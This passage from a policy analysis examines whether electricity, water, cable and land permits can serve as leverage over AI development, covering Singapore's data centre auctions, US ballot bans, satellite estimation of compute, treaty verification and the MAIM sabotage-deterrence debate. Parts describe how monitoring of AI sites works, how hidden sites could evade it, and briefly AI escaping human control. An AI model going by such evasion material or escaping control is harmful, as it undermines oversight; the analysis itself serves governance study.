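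The new administration kept the offer of land but dropped the conditions on AI. Executive orders are generally vulnerable to such changes, but this one also suggests that the land was what developers and both administrations actually wanted. The Commerce Department had also renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Singapore's pause and reopening

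Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It is a small, hot country that imports nearly all its fuel, and data centres were using about 7 percent of its electricity by 2020. The government ended the pause in January 2022. It now sets an amount of new capacity and makes companies compete for it, instead of approving any project that meets the planning rules.

The first competition opened that July. Applicants had to show that their data centres would use no more than 0.3 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for every unit that reached the computers, a demanding standard in the tropics. Officials also considered what each project would do for the economy. In July 2023 they divided about 80 megawatts among four winners: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of the data centre company AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

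The amounts are small by the standards of frontier AI. In 2024 the government said it would allow at least 300 more megawatts, which is less than the capacity of the computing equipment now running at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus. A second competition opened in December 2025 for at least 200 megawatts and asked applicants to get half their power from green sources.

Singapore's government could set these terms because it controls all the country's land and electricity, and because companies want to be in a financial centre where many subsea cables land. Ireland's regulator is in a similar position and requires new data centres to provide their own generation or storage.

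Much of the demand moved to the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had very few data centres in 2021 and now has one of the largest clusters in Southeast Asia. Users in Singapore would not notice the extra distance. Singapore achieved its aims of getting efficient buildings and keeping its electricity demand down, but it did not slow the region's growth. Microsoft and ByteDance, which both develop AI, could build in Johor instead.

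### The November 2026 votes

Ballot measures give American voters a less precise way to restrict data centres. On 3 November 2026, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where the developer Applied Digital had already started building a campus.

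Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them altogether. Illinois had seven, and all went against the industry.

A limit of 25 megawatts, roughly the size of the sites Singapore approved in 2023, leaves room for about 9,000 AI chips, based on Epoch AI's power allowance per rack. A company could run a useful chatbot service at a site that size but could not train a frontier model there.

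Voters' reasons were mostly local. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity demand, the amount of land used, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on utilities. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports anger over bills and pollution, and links the votes to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers. In Texas, resentment of tax breaks played a part. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that politicians who say they have no money for schools "are also giving billions to data centers".

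None of these accounts gives the dangers of AI itself as a main reason. Some voters may well have had them in mind, since AI was a prominent issue in the election, but the measures would look the same if the buildings had been for ordinary data storage.

These measures have limited reach. A town's ban covers only land inside the town, and a developer can often find a site beyond the boundary. Project Blue, for example, survived Tucson's refusal to annex its land. Zoning changes generally leave existing buildings alone. Some of the Illinois questions were advisory, so officials can ignore the answer, though they may not want to. Forty towns and counties are also a small share of the country's more than 3,000 counties and many thousands of towns.

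A statewide ban would be much harder to avoid. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause approvals of data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, and the veto stood. Legislators in New York, Georgia, Vermont and other states proposed similar pauses. Abbott's freeze on Texas connections, which he imposed without a vote, has had a larger effect than any of these bills.

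More states may follow. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio has more than 200 data centres in operation, and Meta is building its Prometheus cluster there. If Ohio and Texas both stopped approving new sites for several years, AI companies would have to revise their plans, though they would still have dozens of other states to choose from. Democrats who want tighter rules also may not want to lose the tax revenue.

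Some campaign promises will also be hard to carry out from the offices the candidates won. James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, but US senators do not vote on state taxes. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, estimates that the exemption costs nearly $3.3 billion.

### Has any connection depended on AI safety?

No known grid, water or cable permit depends on how a company tests, secures or restricts its AI models. Executive Order 14141 came closest, but it concerned leases of federal land and lapsed before anyone signed one.

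| Power | Who holds it | Main condition | Result so far | Did it reach AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cable licence | FCC, advised by Team Telecom | No control or important equipment from foreign adversaries | Pacific Light lost its Hong Kong link | No |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | State utility commission and ERCOT | Large new sites must be able to disconnect in an emergency | No known disconnection | No |
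| Executive Order 14141 | Defense and Energy departments | Protection of model weights and government evaluations | Revoked after six months | It would have |
| Singapore's competitions | Singapore's government | Efficiency, green power and economic value | About 80 megawatts awarded in 2023 | No |
| Local ballot measures | Voters in towns and counties | Limits on size, or outright bans | New restrictions in about 40 places | No |

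The FCC did consider bringing AI into cable licensing. In a proposal, the FCC (2025) asked how it could use licences to spread American AI technology, for example by favouring cables that land in countries aligned with American technology standards or cables that connect to data centres with trusted equipment. It also asked about the security risks of using foreign AI to run cables. None of these questions was about whether the AI that a cable would help was safe.

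The June 2026 draft put off any further requirements on AI and cables. It cites a January letter to the FCC from Anthropic, an AI developer, about the security risks that come with growing demand for bandwidth. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026) reports a cable industry group's reply in May that the company's comments contained technical errors. The dispute was about how to protect cables, and no one suggested that Anthropic should have to meet safety conditions to use one.

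Proposals from outside government have a similar focus. Frazier argues that American success in AI depends on subsea cables and wants Congress to attach more conditions to landing licences. Operators would have to install threat-detecting sensors, report suspicious activity and hold a repair contract of at least ten years. Frazier also wants higher fines, since the American fine for deliberately damaging a cable is only $5,000, compared with more than $150,000 in New Zealand. The licence conditions aim to protect AI companies' connections rather than restrain the companies.

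Utilities and data centre developers usually keep their contracts confidential, and governments do not publish everything in their security agreements, so a condition on AI could exist without being public. This seems unlikely, because a utility has no obvious interest in how a model is tested, and a government that had won such a promise from an AI company would probably publicise it.

### Powers that leave no record

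Some of these powers are weaker than the legal record suggests. The record includes rules that won't take effect for years. Nobody knows how a court would treat the FCC's presumption against Chinese companies, or how smoothly Texas could disconnect a gigawatt of computers during a storm. The November measures are a month old, and developers may challenge some of them. Some towns may also have banned projects that nobody was planning to build.

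It also understates others. Google and Facebook began to give up on Hong Kong before any official recommendation, and if they had done so before applying, the record would show an ordinary cable to Taiwan. A developer that hears a utility commissioner is hostile may choose another state. Such cases produce no refusal for researchers to count, and they may be more common than those that do.

The lack of AI safety conditions is similarly hard to interpret. Regulators may have concluded that the law did not allow them. FERC's rejection of most of PJM's plan, over a much more ordinary condition, would give them reason to think so. But it is just as likely that few regulators have considered such conditions, because grid engineers and water boards don't see AI safety as their job. The record doesn't show whether the conditions are unworkable or just untried. Executive Order 14141 was the one experiment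 that might have shown which, but it ended before it produced a result.

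## Arguments for and against using infrastructure as leverage

No government has made a grid, water or cable permit depend on AI safety, so the argument about whether one should is mostly theoretical. It draws on political scientists' work on banks and the internet and on AI researchers' work on chips, neither of which was mainly about substations or cooling towers.

### Hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. For example, a new bank usually joins the payment system that most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. No bank then gains much by leaving alone, even for a better system. Companies build hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut off an opponent (the "chokepoint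 effect").

SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, is a clear example of infrastructure used as leverage. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European Union rules. By contrast, the United States could obtain data from American internet companies without anyone's help, but it had no domestic institutions that could make those companies cut another country off. To cut a country off, a government therefore needs a suitable law as well as a hub such as SWIFT.

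Subsea cables have hub-like points, such as the crossing of Egypt, but Egypt has no practical way to exclude one AI developer. The United States has gained more legal power over cables since 2019. The FCC now presumes against granting cable licenses to companies that foreign adversaries control, and American officials kept the Pacific Light cable out of Hong Kong. These powers work against Chinese carriers and equipment makers that want to reach America, but they would do little to an American company training a model in Wisconsin.

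According to *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?*, governments that apply this theory to cables often overstate it and may create the danger they fear. These governments are steering companies onto separate routes, and Google and Meta designed their Echo and Apricot cables to avoid landing in China. Separate networks cost more, so each tends to have fewer routes and slower repairs. A state that shares no cables with its rival can also cut the rival's cables without hurting itself.

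Farrell and Newman's theory fits electricity and water badly. They say it is unlikely to apply to commodities that have many suppliers and need no network. Electricity needs a network, but its hubs are regional. PJM runs the largest American grid, but a developer that builds in Texas doesn't need it. Water networks are smaller still.

A true chokepoint must meet four conditions: AI work stops without it, bypassing it is slow or expensive, one party controls it, and that party can exclude a single user. The grid meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, because a developer can bring in turbines. It usually fails the third in the United States, where utilities, regional operators and state commissions share control. The owner of a substation that feeds one campus can physically cut off that campus, though the law may forbid it. Water fails the first condition wherever a site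 can cool itself with air, and subsea cables fail it for training at a single site.

### Why chips are easier to govern

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing hardware suits regulation better than data or algorithms do. They give four reasons. Large clusters of chips are detectable, because they need big buildings and a lot of power. Chips are excludable, since a seller can refuse to deliver them. They are quantifiable, because a regulator can count them and look up how fast each one is. And very few companies can make them. (They also warn that careless controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.)

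Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, show that only a few companies can make key parts of the AI chip supply chain. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They argue that, in the worst case, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

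The three outside connections have some of these properties, but none has all four:

| Property | Electricity | Water | Subsea cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes at large sites, but other industries look similar | Mainly where the site evaporates it | Cables are easy to find, but encryption hides AI traffic |
| Excludable | Physically yes, legally seldom | Yes, but dry cooling replaces it | Rarely without harming other users |
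| Quantifiable | Precisely, though computing per watt keeps rising | Poor guide to computing | Capacity is known, AI's share is not |
| Few suppliers | Thousands of utilities in the US | Tens of thousands of US water systems | About 600 cables with many owners |

A regulator can meter a site's electricity use almost perfectly, but a limit on electricity doesn't reliably limit AI computing, because each generation of chips does more computing per watt. If chips became twice as efficient, a 100-megawatt limit would allow twice as much computing. The regulator also can't tell from a meter what the chips are working on, since a site that answers customers' questions can draw the same power as one that trains a new model.

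The main obstacle to excluding a customer from the grid is legal. A chip company can decline an order, but American utilities generally have to serve the customers in their area on equal terms. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan partly because it appeared to discriminate against large loads.

The market for the equipment is more concentrated than the market for the services it provides. Three companies dominate the market for large gas turbines, and four build most of the world's subsea cables. A government could restrict this equipment as it restricts chips, but that would also affect power companies and telecoms operators everywhere, and an AI developer could use smaller engines instead of large turbines. Few customers outside computing need the most advanced AI chips, so controls on them do less harm to everyone else.

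### Offering speed

The best case for using infrastructure as leverage relies on rewards. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose fast-track reviews for data centres that meet certain criteria, such as using clean energy, paying for grid upgrades or accepting power cuts when supply is short. They argue that a government that can shorten the wait will have a lot of freedom to choose what to ask for in return.

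The cost of delay supports the case for using grid connections as leverage. A three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre an estimated $178 million. If that cost scales with capacity, a government that could connect a 1-gigawatt campus three months sooner would be offering its developer a benefit worth about $1.8 billion. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, or protecting it better against theft, would probably cost far less, so the developer would have good reason to agree to such measures in exchange for a faster connection.

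But the offer is worth only as much as its advantage over the developer's next best option, so it is worth nothing if a neighbouring state promises the same date with no conditions. Governments can also speed up only their own reviews, not transformer deliveries, and those reviews were a small part of the wait in Wisconsin.

A host country's bargaining position improves once the campus is built, a shift that students of foreign investment call the obsolescing bargain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a company with capital sunk in a country is easier to inspect and negotiate with than one that serves it from abroad. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so the developer has a lot of capital at stake. But a developer that expects new demands later will want a contract that rules them out, or will build somewhere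 else. It can also move the chips, which account for much of the cost.

A host country's influence over the models is less certain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that hosting does not automatically give a country control over what foreign companies train there. But they think a bloc hosting even a single-digit share of the world's computing could do real harm by threatening to take it offline, much as oil exporters can. That would give the bloc leverage over AI companies and their customers, but using it would discourage future investors.

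### Seeing data centres from above

Infrastructure may be more useful for monitoring AI development than for stopping it, because a large AI site needs power and cooling equipment that is hard to hide.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers estimate a site's computing power from images. They find candidate sites through news reports, permits and satellite photographs, then look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which warehouses rarely have together. They identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products uses these measurements to estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove. The researchers divide that figure by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power of the computing equipment, then multiply by 1.2 to 1.4 to get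 the whole site's peak demand.

Seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, were counted at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. The model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' flow at 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Converting power into a chip count requires estimating which chips the owner had probably received by the time the site opened. A chip that draws 700 watts needs about 1.2 kilowatts including its share of the servers and networking, so 100 megawatts of computing equipment would include about 82,000 of them.

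Individual estimates are less exact than the Omaha one. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. The model's results were 77 to 118 percent of the other estimates Epoch AI had for comparison, but this is a generous test because the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data. They think 80 percent of their estimates of computing power capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

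The biggest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch's researchers mistook the air-cooled units at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Epoch now estimates 369 megawatts for the computing equipment there.

They can also miss sites. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Sites under 100 megawatts attract less news coverage, and many places don't publish permits. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Nobody outside the companies has a complete record of sites, though some of the gap in Epoch AI's database is deliberate, because its researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later.

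*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares satellite images with a company's announcements. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August. FAS concludes that images work well for following construction but much less well for finding sites from scratch or judging what a finished site is doing.

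Thermal images may help monitor finished sites. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published one that it says shows near-real-time activity at a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. But that site was a bitcoin mine, so a hot building full of computers might have nothing to do with AI.

### Using these signals to check a treaty

Several groups have proposed treaties to limit the most powerful AI systems, and most want satellites to help enforce them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would look for sites with unusually high power use and then send inspectors. Scher and colleagues argue that countries could share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025)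 also combines satellite images with inspections, and adds information from companies that supply data centres.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart rate visual and infrared satellite monitoring as feasible within a year. But they think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings.

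Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site these methods can detect at about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. A building of about 2,000 square metres could hold that many chips, and a cluster of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small. A 1-megawatt site needs only the kind of chiller found at hospitals and hotels, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

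Power records have the same weakness. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on what a treaty forbids. Using Epoch AI's figure for the H100, 10,000 of them can perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second at most. Proposed treaties ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At top speed, the site would reach the limit in:

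| Treaty limit (operations) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 14 hours |
| 10^25 | 6 days |
| 10^27 | 19 months |

Real training runs are slower, perhaps by a factor of three. Satellites would be a strong check on the loosest limit, because breaking it would take either a much larger site or several years. They would be nearly useless for checking the strictest limit, the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. That draft also requires monitoring of any cluster larger than about 16 H100s, so it has to rely mainly on tracking chips.

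A government that wanted to cheat would hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the 20.2 million AI chips have no known owner, and think that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Spreading the chips across ordinary buildings would make them harder to detect but also harder to use together, although low-bandwidth training methods are reducing that difficulty.

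Satellite monitoring differs from Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect because any government or company can buy the images, so no one has an exclusive advantage. The parties to a treaty can use the images to check each other's claims, but an attacker can also use them to find the largest sites.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think this exposure could be useful. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, make the case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their argument runs as follows:

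1. Advanced AI might automate AI research, so a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming one.
2. A country that got there first would endanger its rivals either way. It might lose control of the system, which would threaten everyone, or keep control and dominate the others.
3. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait.
4. They would have the means, from covert tampering with a training run to physical attacks on data centres.
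5. Every government expects this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage a rival's AI projects if it seeks dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Escalation runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes. Possible targets include power plants and cooling systems, so infrastructure that is poorly suited to regulating AI would be used for deterrence.

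States would have to work to maintain Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the nuclear powers deliberately preserved their vulnerability to each other, most famously in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The equivalent measures for AI would include an agreed escalation ladder, verification, perhaps joint off-switches, and keeping large stocks of chips away from rogue governments and extremists.

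The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is easy to detect, whereas under MAIM a country threatens to strike first, in response to a research project whose progress it has to guess. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who favour an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that such a regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Satellites can show that a rival has built a 2-gigawatt campus, but not whether the model inside is about to start improving itself or is doing routine work for customers.

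The MIRI researchers list precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. These show that governments do sabotage dangerous projects. They are weaker evidence for mutual deterrence, because Iran had no comparable ability to stop American projects, and the Allies were already at war with Germany.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to MAIM mainly because it could lead to escalation. Deterrence works only if the key decision-makers on both sides already believe in it, and in any large government someone may not know about the policy and could mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. The paper concedes that an unrestrained AI race also raises the risk of escalation, so this objection counts against MAIM only if there is an alternative with less risk. The paper also predicts that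 MAIM will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will let countries do the same work with less equipment.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, called the proposal's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

Hendrycks and a colleague replied in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They see the bid for total dominance as the coercive act, and argue that threatening to sabotage it preserves a balance of power. They also expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones, which partly answers the worry about shared beliefs, and they think norms will adapt. The reply about self-defence is reasonable as ethics, but it doesn't settle how a government would react when its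 own data centre was shut down, since most governments regard their own projects as defensive.

Hardening is probably the most serious obstacle to using infrastructure as leverage. A brief loss of power sets a training run back only about 45 minutes on average, so sabotage at that level would be a nuisance. Destroying equipment can cause months of delay, as the strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf did, but it is an act of war. The escalation ladder therefore has a gap between sabotage that a government might tolerate and sabotage that would stop the project.

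Ordinary engineering decisions make sabotage less effective, though companies may not make them for that reason. Companies split training across sites because power is scarce, copy their checkpoints elsewhere because chips fail, and buy spare turbines because grid connections take a long time. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes preserving mutual vulnerability by agreement. That would mean asking companies to leave expensive sites exposed to accidents and criminals as well as to foreign governments.

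RAND researchers have since proposed the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the race is dangerous mainly because governments expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient so that conflict becomes less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

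MAIM and resilience both depend on uncertain assumptions. MAIM requires data centres to stay fragile and governments to judge each other's progress correctly. Resilience works only if a country can withstand a rival's lead, and it offers little protection if the danger is an AI system that escapes everyone's control. On the narrower question of who should own spare transformers and second power feeds, resilience has an advantage because it also protects against storms.

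### Would limits move AI elsewhere?

A common objection to using infrastructure as leverage is that developers would leave. If one government limits electricity for AI, they will build where electricity is plentiful and the rules are weaker, and that government will lose both the data centre and its influence.

Within a country, developers plainly avoid obstacles by choosing friendly states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute America's speed to this "jurisdictional arbitrage". When Singapore paused new data centres, much of the demand moved across the border to Johor in Malaysia.

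Moving abroad is harder but looks attractive on paper. The same researchers modelled the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. The United Arab Emirates ranked first and the United States second, but a one-year delay in the United States dropped it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Speed explains most of the ranking. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because of Germany's queue for grid connections.

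Malaysia shows why security officials worry about where data-centre capacity goes. Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, quote a local investor who said that Chinese companies were the main customers of data centres there. American export controls prevent those companies from importing the best chips into China, but the companies could rent the chips in Malaysia. Singapore's pause on new data centres helped to create the Malaysian cluster, although the export controls would have sent Chinese customers abroad even without it.

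Most frontier AI has stayed in the United States despite years of grid queues, which is evidence against using infrastructure as leverage. The United States had roughly three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, and the European Union had less than 5 percent. Companies that couldn't get a grid connection mostly brought in turbines or moved to another state.

The alternatives abroad also have limits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. A 5-gigawatt campus running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, more than 5 percent of the Gulf total. In their model, a prolonged war would drop the UAE to sixth place. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for each $100 million of cover.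 At that rate, insuring a gigawatt of computing equipment, which Epoch AI prices at $38 billion, would cost $1.9 billion a year, if insurers would provide that much cover.

A limit would slow a project even if the developer moved it abroad. A developer that gives up on an American site and starts again in the Gulf faces another 22 months or so, and that delay matters to anyone who wants time for safety research to catch up.

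Finally, companies that build abroad are still subject to their home country's laws. An American developer with a campus in Malaysia still answers to American regulators, and its chips are still subject to American export rules. The Biden administration tried to use this authority in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required American data centre companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States and no more than a quarter outside the United States and 18 close partners. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before it took effect. A rule like this would use control over chips to limit displacement directly. Displacement is therefore a strong argument against local limits on power but a weaker one against national rules that apply to a company and its hardware wherever they are.

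### Building with allies

If AI capacity is going to spread, some analysts would rather steer it towards friendly countries. Collins and Bronk propose that the United States and its allies jointly finance data centres abroad, along with the power plants to run them. They are particularly concerned with Southeast Asia, where they say companies linked to China may be able to influence power grids and 147 power plants. They cite mobile networks as a warning. Huawei equipment spread around the world before Washington offered a good alternative, and Germany may now have to spend nearly $2.5 billion to remove it.

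Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a looser coalition in which democracies speed up approvals for one another's projects. Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has a cool climate and Australia has sun. With India included, the group would generate considerably more electricity than China. They say the aim is to shift the balance towards democracies without speeding up AI overall, but they don't explain what would prevent an overall speedup if every member approved projects faster.

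Countries that depend on someone else's AI have their own reasons to cooperate. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that a few companies and governments could withhold AI from whole countries, because its supply is far more concentrated than trade in most commodities. It suggests formal agreements to guarantee access, modelled on the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold emergency oil reserves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that, unlike oil, AI capability can't be stockpiled. Countries can, however, host each other's computing. France and the UAE agreed in 2025 on a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in France, which gives the UAE computing capacity out of range of Iranian drones.

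A coalition could also make infrastructure a better source of leverage. A developer that dislikes one country's conditions can build in a neighboring country, but it would have fewer alternatives if all the coalition's members attached the same conditions to faster permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want common standards for transparency and reporting AI incidents, though they present them separately from the criteria for faster permits.

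Countries that wanted to use infrastructure as leverage together would first have to stop undercutting one another. India offers data centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, Britain promises cheaper electricity and quicker grid connections in its AI Growth Zones, and France advertises sites that can connect almost immediately. All three are competing for the same developers, so each has reason to ask less of them than the others do.
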